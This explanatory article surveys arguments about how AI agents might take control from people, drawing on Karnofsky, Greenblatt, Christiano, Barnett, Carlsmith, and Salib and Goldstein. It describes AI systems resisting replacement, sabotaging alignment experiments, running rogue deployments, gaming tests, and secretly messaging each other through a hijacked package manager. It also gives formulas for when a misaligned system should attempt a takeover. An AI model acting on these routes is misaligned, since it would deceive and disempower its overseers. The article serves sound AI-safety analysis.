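# How an economy of AI agents could take control from people: ownership, alliances, persuasion and force

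## What a parallel AI economy is and what losing control would mean

A parallel AI economy is production and trade done mostly by AI systems, beside or inside the human economy. None exists as of December 2026. The idea matters to AI safety because AI systems in such an economy might earn, produce and decide more than people do, and people might then lose the ability to steer their own affairs. Writers on the subject disagree about whether that loss would follow and how it would happen.

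Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stated the worry plainly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumed a very large number of AI systems about as capable as people, which earn money and rent computers to run more copies of themselves. Most earlier accounts had centered on a machine far smarter than any person. Karnofsky thought that systems of roughly human ability might together build a "virtual economy" that matched or outgrew ours.

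### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software, payments or machines. For example, a program that logs in to a shop's accounts, gathers the invoices, fills in the tax return and pays the tax is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to file the return is not.

The AI population means all the copies of AI systems running at one time, with each copy counted as one worker. If a law firm has 300 copies of one model reading contracts, they add 300 to the population, even though the firm pays for a single product. When the firm switches them off at night, the population falls by 300. The count is a rough measure of how much work is being done, since one copy may read as much as ten clerks while another sits idle waiting for a reply.

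In a parallel AI economy, agents at one company might design a pump, agents at another quote for the castings, and agents at a haulier book the lorries, with no person reading the contracts. The pump may end up in somebody's house or cooling a data centre that runs more agents. As more of the trade goes towards running agents, the AI economy depends less on human customers.

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that differ from what its developers and users intended. Suppose a developer trains a bookkeeping agent by rewarding it when clients are satisfied. The agent might learn to hide its mistakes, because clients who see no mistakes are satisfied. The developer didn't intend this and may find it hard to spot. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that developers have little insight into whether their systems have goals,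 or what those goals would be.

A takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world's main decisions against people's wishes, whether by force or not. It would be a takeover if the AI systems that fly a country's drones stopped obeying its generals and started giving orders. It would also be one if AI systems held so much of the power grid and the public debt that governments couldn't shut them down when they wanted to.

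Disempowerment is wider. It means people's lasting loss of the ability to steer their economies, states and culture, whether or not anyone sought it. Imagine a country that still votes, but whose ministers pass on whatever their AI advisers recommend because nobody in the ministries understands the budget any more. A new government wins an election on a promise to change course and finds no staff who could do it. Nobody has seized anything. A takeover that lasts always brings disempowerment, while disempowerment can arrive without a takeover. (Karnofsky uses the word more narrowly, for what misaligned AI systems would do to people on purpose.)

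Neither a parallel AI economy nor a loss of control necessarily means human extinction. Karnofsky told Wiblin that even if AI systems with their own values teamed up and took over, it is "really unclear" whether everyone would die, since leaving people a decent life on Earth might take very little of the AI systems' resources. Karnofsky also said that there would still be a danger if AI systems did exactly what people want, because whoever led the way on AI could then hold a great deal of power and might be someone very bad.

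### How AI labour differs from human labour

Once developers have trained an AI to do a job, they can copy it without training each copy. Training a model costs far more than running it, just as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running it costs a user. This is why Karnofsky's estimates of the AI population start in the hundreds of millions.

AI labour also runs as fast, and in as many sessions at once, as the available compute allows (compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems). A human lawyer has perhaps eight good hours in a day, while an agent can work through the night or split a job among fifty copies and finish it in a morning. Some work will still have to wait for concrete to set, courts to rule or customers to decide.

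The most important difference for an economy is that revenue turns directly into more workers. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour in rented chips and clients pay $10 an hour for its work. The remaining $8 can rent chips for four more copies. If they find work at the same price, the five copies make $40 an hour after paying for chips, enough to rent chips for another twenty. A firm with human workers and the same margins could grow this fast only if it found people to hire, and a new person takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

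This growth cannot go on forever. If *p* is the hourly price of a copy's work and *c* is the hourly cost of its chips, each copy can pay for (*p* − *c*)/*c* more copies, which is four in the example. But as copies multiply, they compete with one another and *p* falls, while rising demand for chips pushes up *c*. Growth stops when *p* and *c* meet, unless somebody builds more chips and power stations, which for now takes a great many human workers. The best AI labour is also expensive today. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

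### Working, owning and deciding

People who talk about AI "running the economy" often mix up three things: AI systems doing most of the work, owning the proceeds, and making the decisions. Each can happen without the others. Imagine a firm in Rotterdam that insures small cargo shipments. Two sisters own it and forty people work there.

Suppose the sisters replace nearly all the staff with agents that price the policies and read and pay the claims. The sisters keep the profits and decide which ports to cover and how much risk to carry. When the agents propose dropping an old customer, the sisters refuse and the customer stays. The AI systems do the work, but they own nothing and make none of the decisions that the sisters care about.

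In a different case, the forty people keep their jobs, but the sisters sell the firm to a trust whose deed directs the profits towards renting computers for one particular AI system. Human trustees run the business and human clerks do the work, but the AI system gets the proceeds. A court might not uphold such a deed. To own the firm outright, the system would need legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Without it, some person or company has to hold the property on the system's behalf, as the trustees do.

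Or the people keep both the jobs and the shares, and the sisters take on an AI adviser that recommends which risks to accept and whom to promote. For three years its advice beats their own judgement, and they stop reading its reasons. Then the managers who could have checked those reasons retire, and the sisters don't replace them. Eventually the sisters sign whatever the AI recommends. The company register is unchanged, but an AI system now makes the decisions.

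Deciding is the hardest of these to observe, because the same people still sign off on decisions. A rough test is whether the sisters could overrule the adviser without soon losing their business. A firm or a whole society loses control when it fails that test on the decisions that matter. Work and ownership affect control indirectly. If agents do all the work, there may be nobody left who can check them, and an agent that owns assets can pay for compute, lawyers and lobbyists. But we can't tell who will be in charge just from a forecast that AI will do 90% of all work.

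### How far the premise holds in December 2026

AI systems are nowhere near out-earning or out-producing people across the economy as a whole, but they do a much larger share of the work inside the companies that build AI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. For its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person ten weeks within a year.

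The models do worse at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models.

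AI agents' success on week-long METR tasks is hard to reconcile with their completing less than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs at OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this gap proves the well-known trend lines are misleading. Naam used benchmark scores to infer how long a task the models should be able to complete with 80% success. The result was 33 times the length OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times the length Google sees. Some of the difference may come from Naam's inference, since METR did not measure those lengths directly. Still, jobs from real offices are a better guide to who does the economy's work, and the agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks there.

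Even so, measured by running time, agents supplied about three quarters of the workdays in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August 2026. The organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to a company post that Fortune (2026) quoted. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that running time is not output, since the figure adds up many agents working in parallel, including agents that other agents start. Non-programmers use agents too. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, rose 56-fold in research at OpenAI and 13-fold in its legal department.

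The Rotterdam distinction between owning and deciding applies here. OpenAI pays for the chips and keeps what the agents produce, so the agents own nothing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how often anyone overrules the agents' suggestions.

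The best outside evidence on what all this labour achieves is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, going through internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

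The public evidence for a twofold speed-up comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version, scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR considered other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public evidence supports a speed-up more firmly than it supports a doubling, and it concerns tasks with clear answers, where the models are strongest.

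A doubling would imply a great deal of AI labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times. Software progress depends on researchers' labour *L* and compute for experiments *C*. In a simple model where both count equally, progress is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), so if only labour increases, it must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra puts the required increase in labour at about ten times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's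 staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Little of this shows in the job statistics. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model of AI's net effect, Goldman estimated that the affected industries were losing about 11,000 jobs a month to AI as of June. Announced job cuts blamed on AI have also fallen, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

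Some of those cuts may not involve AI doing anybody's job. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. In August, a Goldman report cited in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) still found AI's effects on employment "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Only a quarter of US workplaces use AI. The AI boom's largest measurable effect on hiring so far has been to add construction jobs linked to data centres, which Goldman puts at 319,000 above trend since 2022.

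### Four routes and four views

From here, AI systems could gain control in several ways. They could buy land and capital, in their own names or through people who front for them, until they held property where nobody could switch them off. They could ally with a government that wants what they offer and protects them in return. They could manipulate people, from a single official to a whole electorate, into handing over power. Or they could use military force, with weapons they already operate or ones they build. Karnofsky's Cold Takes has early versions of all of these, and he expected AI systems to combine them.

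Opinion on what would happen divides roughly four ways. Karnofsky thinks a large population of misaligned AI systems could organise and seize control. Another view is that AI systems would gain power by working, trading and accumulating property under the same laws as everyone else. Some expect people to hand over one task after another because it pays, until they can no longer take the tasks back, without AI systems ever plotting or trying to take power. Others think people would stay in charge of an economy in which machines did nearly all the work, much as the sisters did in the first version of their firm.

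## The view that a large AI population could seize control

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems had, for whatever reason, joined forces to overthrow humanity. He argued that they could succeed, meaning that they could literally kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought they could do this without what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to hack computers all over the world or design weapons that no army could resist.

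### The argument step by step

Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. After training it, the developer can use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies use their earnings to rent more chips and do research that lets each chip run more copies, so the population climbs into the billions. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, and together they could build the "virtual economy" that rivals the human one. They use that wealth to acquire property where nobody can switch them off, and there they build or capture enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

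The AI systems do not need bodies for the early steps. Karnofsky compared them to a population of skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. These people could hire helpers on Earth, operate machines remotely and buy whatever they needed.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a huge workforce to a huge economy. Karnofsky suggests, for example, that the copies would earn money by trading on financial markets, where one trader's gain is mostly another's loss. A few hundred million expert traders would soon compete the profits away. New drugs and machines do create wealth, but testing them, building them and getting them approved by a regulator can take years.

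Hundreds of millions of new workers would also be hard to employ. The manager of a commodity-trading firm who was given a million extra staff would spend months deciding what they should do. A rival developer might well catch up before the first one had found work for all its AI workers. This objection is weaker than it was in 2022, because AI systems can manage each other (OpenAI's agents already start other agents) and firms are getting years of practice with less capable ones. Some kinds of work also need far fewer workers. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers have driven AI progress so far. A few tens of thousands of AI workers as good as those researchers should therefore speed it up a great deal, long before AI systems rival humanity in number.

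### How many copies

Karnofsky took his figures from a report in which Cotra estimated the computing needs of future AI systems. If training takes *C* operations, running one copy takes *r* operations per second, and a year has *s* seconds (about 31.5 million), then the training chips can run this many copies for a year:

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *s*)

Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The same number of operations used for training could run 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷), or about 320 million, copies for a year. His footnote gives a similar total of 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or "about 300 million years' worth". The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he put at 5 billion. But running day and night, they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

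Nobody has yet trained a model with close to 10³⁰ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The computation needed to run a model is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, needed roughly 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, the word fragment that language models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. Multiplying the operations per token by this speed gives the last row here.

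| Assumptions | Training operations | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| GPT-6 Astra's training, Karnofsky's running cost | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra's training, GPT-5's running cost | 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹² to 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.5 to 9 million |

The last row is a high estimate. It leaves out the long documents agents have to read, GPT-6 Astra may well use more compute per token than GPT-5, and chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them.

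In October 2025 Epoch AI reached a similar figure by starting instead from its estimate that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make the models equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do what METR's human testers did in eight hours, which would reduce the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

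Estimates for the whole world are higher. Epoch AI has since estimated how many agents could soon exist on all the world's chips. The upper bound is nearly 2 billion, if they all run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Karnofsky's 320 million copies are therefore 35 to 210 times as many as one developer's training chips could run today. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run would reach 10³⁰ operations around the start of 2031, five years earlier than Karnofsky assumed. The number of copies would grow more slowly, because larger models need more compute to run. If developers split the extra compute evenly between a larger model and more training data, *N* grows with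 the square root of *C*. The chips for a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-6 Astra's could then run about 32 times as many copies, or 50 to 290 million. So a population near Karnofsky's is plausible for the early 2030s if the trend holds.

His next step, to billions of copies, is slower than he made it sound. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the number of copies takes almost two years, unless the copies outbid other users for chips or find ways to run on fewer of them.

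### The AI headquarters and the off switch

Karnofsky conceded that the AI systems would have a harder time because most of them would run on servers in a few places that people could shut down or attack. They would need what he called an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

He expected people to do most of the preparation. Companies would put AI systems in charge of more and more because it was profitable, and misaligned systems would mostly behave, much as people who hope for a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, some of the systems would look for a base of operations. They could win over human helpers with money, threats, lies or honest promises of better treatment later, and have the helpers rent land and servers in their own names. They could exploit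 holes in a company's security and use its computers for themselves while faking useful work. They could also make a deal with a government, which the researcher Carl Shulman has explored further. Systems whose base survived its first months could buy more property and chips, and might soon have enough weapons and allies that states would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

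With the chips of 2025, a huge AI population would not fit into a fairly small space, possibly underground, as Karnofsky thought it might. At the end of that year OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 1.9 gigawatts of power, or 1.1 kilowatts per chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies by Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each one needs, if no capacity goes to waste. A hundred million copies would therefore need 11 gigawatts, nearly six times what OpenAI had. A million copies would need about 110 megawatts, the power of an ordinary large data centre. Such a building would be visible, so secrecy would depend on nobody finding out what its computers were doing. Karnofsky's human front men, or a deceived company, would hide that better than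 a bunker would.

People may also depend too heavily on AI systems to switch them off. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done. The workers could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, he said.

Karnofsky also did not think people would be safe if they kept the number of human-level AI systems small. Anyone who can rent enough chips can run many AI systems, so there would be what Shulman called "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could break into a few servers, copy itself, find some human allies and pass off its growing business as a trading firm. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably use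 less than half of the world's AI computing power, which would leave more than half to others.

The same spread of chips gives sceptics reason to doubt that one group of AI systems could overpower all the others. The chips have many owners, and Google DeepMind was close behind OpenAI in computing capacity at the end of 2025. Karnofsky replied that a balance among human owners doesn't help if the AI systems side with each other against all the owners, because then only the totals on each side matter. He is right if the AI systems would unite, which he assumed at the outset.

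### Greenblatt's five routes

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five ways AI systems could take over. Two of them require AI systems far more capable than people. Such systems might invent technology so advanced that it gives them military superiority almost at once (his example was nanotechnology), or they might out-plan people and persuade them to act wildly against their own interests. Greenblatt was unsure whether such strong persuasion is possible.

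The other three could begin with AI systems of roughly human ability, provided they were fast and well coordinated. In one, escaped systems build their own industrial base and then kill most people with biological weapons. Greenblatt thought this was technically feasible, but noted that the AI systems might ruin themselves if nobody was left to maintain their machines. They would need enough robots, or some loyal or captive people, to do that work. He said human groups have not managed anything like such a takeover, partly because people don't want to and partly because plotters have to trust recruits who may give them away. Another route is a sudden coup by robot armies that rival states have built against each other.

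In Greenblatt's remaining story, which he called the most plausible, people give the AI systems everything they need. The systems cure diseases and expand industry, and everyone is relieved that AI turned out well. But the systems also secretly sabotage the experiments that would have shown they were misaligned. People keep giving them compute, factories and eventually armies, until the systems have such an advantage that it hardly matters whether anyone finds out. Greenblatt could even imagine people never finding out.

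He didn't defend this ranking at length, but its appeal is easy to see. All the other routes require a bold move that could fail, often against people who are still strong. In this one, humans do the building, and commercial and military competition gives them reason to hurry. Its weak point is that the deception has to last for years, across several companies, while people who suspect it are looking for it. Greenblatt expected deception to get easier once AI systems did nearly all of a company's research, because the staff might no longer know even which programs its computers had run. He called the result a "rogue deployment", in which AI systems use the company's own chips without anyone monitoring them, which would put the headquarters Karnofsky described inside the developer's data centre.

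### Acting early or waiting

An AI system that expects people to hand it power has good reason to keep quiet, because each year it runs more of the economy and its chance of taking control goes up. But before it acts, the developer may replace it with a model that has different goals.

A system that cares only about taking over should choose between acting now and waiting by comparing its chances of success. Let *p* be its chance of succeeding now, *d* the probability that it gets replaced or caught in the next two years, and *q* its chance of succeeding after two years if it does not. It should wait if (1 − *d*) × *q* is greater than *p*. Suppose *p* is 5% and *q* is 40%. If *d* is 80%, waiting gives an 8% chance, so it should wait. If *d* is 90%, waiting gives only a 4% chance, so it should act now.

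Developers release new leading models every few months, so *d* ought to be high for any current one. A high *d* matters less if the successor has the same goals, and Greenblatt worries that a misaligned system doing AI research might arrange that by tampering with the next model's training. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI system might also hurry because it is impatient, or because people might get organised, either after AI systems had done enough safety work for them or after something had frightened them into a crackdown.

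Greenblatt would like to turn the timing of a takeover attempt to people's advantage. If safety measures improve faster than the models do, a misaligned system's chances shrink with time, so it has to act while it is still weak. The attempt will probably fail, and the developer then has a real case to study and to show the world. If the models improve faster, the system does better to wait until an attempt is likely to work, so a few years without one would tell us little about the risk.

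### Warning signs

Karnofsky guessed that there would be some warnings, but didn't think people could count on them to stop a takeover in time. He noted that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

Dwarkesh Patel challenged this view when he interviewed Greenblatt in August 2026 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel argued that before any AI system took over the world, others would have done billions of dollars of damage, or killed a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, and society would insist on a real solution. Greenblatt agreed that this might happen, but he could also imagine the United States and China carrying on because they were racing each other, even though both knew the problem remained. In that scenario, companies would train away the misbehaviour they could see, and incidents would become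 rarer and worse, though each would look manageable.

The record of 2026 so far partly supports both of them. Patel described how AI systems inside OpenAI had broken into a software package manager and used it to leave each other notes, which helped them do well on the company's tests. Staff noticed after about a month, and the harm was small. But the systems apparently tried again after OpenAI shut the scheme down, and OpenAI still released more capable models that autumn.

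### How likely people think it is

Estimating takeover risk also requires a motive, which Karnofsky left out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt suggested reward hacking, which means getting a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task. Companies punish the cheating they catch, but training still rewards the rest, so models may learn to cheat whenever people can't find out. As models take over AI research and work in large teams on things that people barely understand, companies catch less and less of the cheating. Eventually, taking control may be the most reliable way for the models to get a high score, or whatever else training has led them to want.

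Patel objected that parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and this doesn't usually produce a generation that plots against them. A model trying to get a high score could hack the computer that keeps the scores and do nothing more. Patel also questioned why a model trained to serve one company would join an uprising with its competitors' models. Greenblatt answered that children are born with instincts to care about their families, and that training pushes AI systems towards high scores far harder than anything pushes a child. If models kept breaking into the scoring computers, he argued, companies would protect those computers better, and might end up selecting for models that plan further ahead. He also thought models from different companies might have more in common than Patel expected, since they have partly shared origins and companies may trade what their systems have learned.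 Patel came away convinced that the cheating could become very destructive, but not that takeover was likely. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at 35 or 40%, and said the actual cause would probably be some quirk they hadn't discussed.

Christiano is more alarmed about the next few years. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking in a personal capacity. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would be in control and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast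 as possible.

A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year unless the industry slows down. Assuming a takeover this soon would need superintelligence, his estimates for an industry that doesn't slow down imply that, if developers reach superintelligence within the year, the chance of a takeover is more than 30%.

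*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of his reasons concern the pace of progress. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic. Other reasons concern the companies' ability to stop. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. A developer that paused for safety might therefore see a rival steal its work and carry on. He also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

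A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly, while Greenblatt's 35 or 40% by 2040 is about 3% a year. Much of that gap is about timing. In August, Greenblatt expected AI systems to fully automate AI research around 2031, and he was speaking before most of the events that Christiano cited. Both men work on AI safety, and their estimates are informed guesses that don't come from a formal model or a count of past cases. The large difference in yearly risk between two people who share most of their assumptions shows how rough the estimates are. Still, Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and his 10% estimate is for the coming year.

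These forecasts support Karnofsky's thesis less than they seem to. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of it and copies itself out, and billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The numbers and the escape are much as Karnofsky imagined them in 2022, but these copies are superhuman, as are the AI systems at the end of Greenblatt's reward-hacking story. Someone could accept both forecasts and still doubt that a few hundred million AI systems of ordinary human ability could seize control.

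## The view that AI systems would gain power lawfully, through work and trade

AI systems might prefer not to seize control even if they could. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks that even systems with their own goals would usually get more of what they want by earning money to buy it than by seizing control.

### Barnett's case for the lawful path

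Barnett gave a short version of the argument in a July 2024 comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024). The usual example in this debate is an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could go to war for the world's steel, but it could also campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend its wages on paperclips.

War would use up resources, and anyone who stood to lose would fight back, including other AI systems. AI systems plotting a war would need allies, any of whom might give them away, and if they lost, the winners could shut them down. Barnett also doubts that all the AI systems would be on one side. He thinks a war of conquest would more likely be between mixed groups of people and AI systems, which would be terrible but not really an AI takeover.

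The argument doesn't assume that AI systems would be weak or kind. Barnett argues that even if a takeover were easy, it might not be worth the trouble, since a system that capable could earn a great deal by trading. He points out that the United States buys what it needs from small countries instead of invading them. He also says that he disagrees with almost everyone on Earth about values, and they have not disempowered him. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because people can't copy themselves and they depend on each other's work far more than advanced AI systems might depend on ours.

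On moral grounds, Barnett objects mainly to AI systems seizing power suddenly, by violence or by breaking the law, and much less to their gaining it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. He asks readers to imagine robots that act, enjoy themselves and suffer exactly as humans do, but are made of silicon. If they lawfully ended up with most of the world's wealth, he would see no more reason to complain than if a group of humans had done so. He accepts that a peaceful takeover could turn out badly, for example if the AI systems that took over had no feelings.

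Nobody knows whether AI systems will have feelings, so the robot example assumes away much of the difficulty. One reader replied that Barnett had also left out people's responsibility as the creators of these systems. If an oracle told us that a nursery full of babies would one day run the world, we would raise them with unusual care. Someone can also agree that AI systems gaining power lawfully is far better than a massacre and still not want people to lose their say over the future.

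### When a takeover attempt beats the lawful alternative

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose essay Barnett was answering, set out what an AI system would have to weigh. In a 2025 version, he compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would consider how much she likes her current job and salary, how much she wants $10 million that she'd have to spend in hiding, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

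For an AI system, let *S* be the value it places on its best lawful option and *A* the value of the world it would control after a takeover. Let *I* be its dislike of what it would have to do to get there, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *p* its chance of success. If the system compares averages, an attempt pays when

*p* × (*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (*S* − *F*) / (*A* − *I* − *F*).

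Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 10 and *F* is −20. If lawful work is worth 60 to the system, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 73%. If its owner plans to replace it next month, so that lawful work is worth only 5, the threshold falls to 23%. People can therefore make an attempt less attractive by offering the system more for good behaviour, without changing its goals.

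The prospect of gains from trade may not deter a system with very large ambitions from attempting a takeover. One of Barnett's critics imagined an AI system that could make 10²² paperclips if it took over the world but only 10¹⁸ by trading. If it values every paperclip equally, has no inhibitions, and would lose only the paperclips it could have gained by trading, it should attempt a takeover at any chance of success better than one in 10,000. A more cautious system might still prefer to trade. Barnett says he would personally take a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe over a 10% chance of controlling 90%, even though the second option would give him about nine times as much on average.

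Carlsmith built the framework to show how much older arguments about AI risk depend on takeover being easy. If *p*, the chance of success, is nearly 1, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are also many ways to take over, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, so even a slight preference for being in charge is enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom described an AI system that takes over the world just to make sure it has really made one paperclip. Carlsmith notes that a 1% chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make this plan much less appealing.

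Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that would find takeover difficult. But a system that works lawfully also gains money and allies, which raise *p*. Barnett would have to show that *S* also rises fast enough to keep lawful work the better choice.

### The game without rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, examines how the law affects this choice. It considers AI systems of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which might lose a fight with them. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to replace it. The system would want to prevent that, and because the state would side with the company, the system might have to disempower everyone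 to do so.

In their model, people and AI systems are two players who each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely, while AI systems attack by stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
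| **AI systems ignore** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring the attack. If people don't attack, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. So attacking is better for the AI systems whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

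Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein also considered a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In their example, people still make the AI systems work for them but treat them better, which moves 1,500 from people to the AI systems. That is more than the 1,000 the AI systems would get in a war, so they do better by obeying, and people keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal suits both sides. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI systems from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI systems. AI systems would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs people money and that people could later withdraw.

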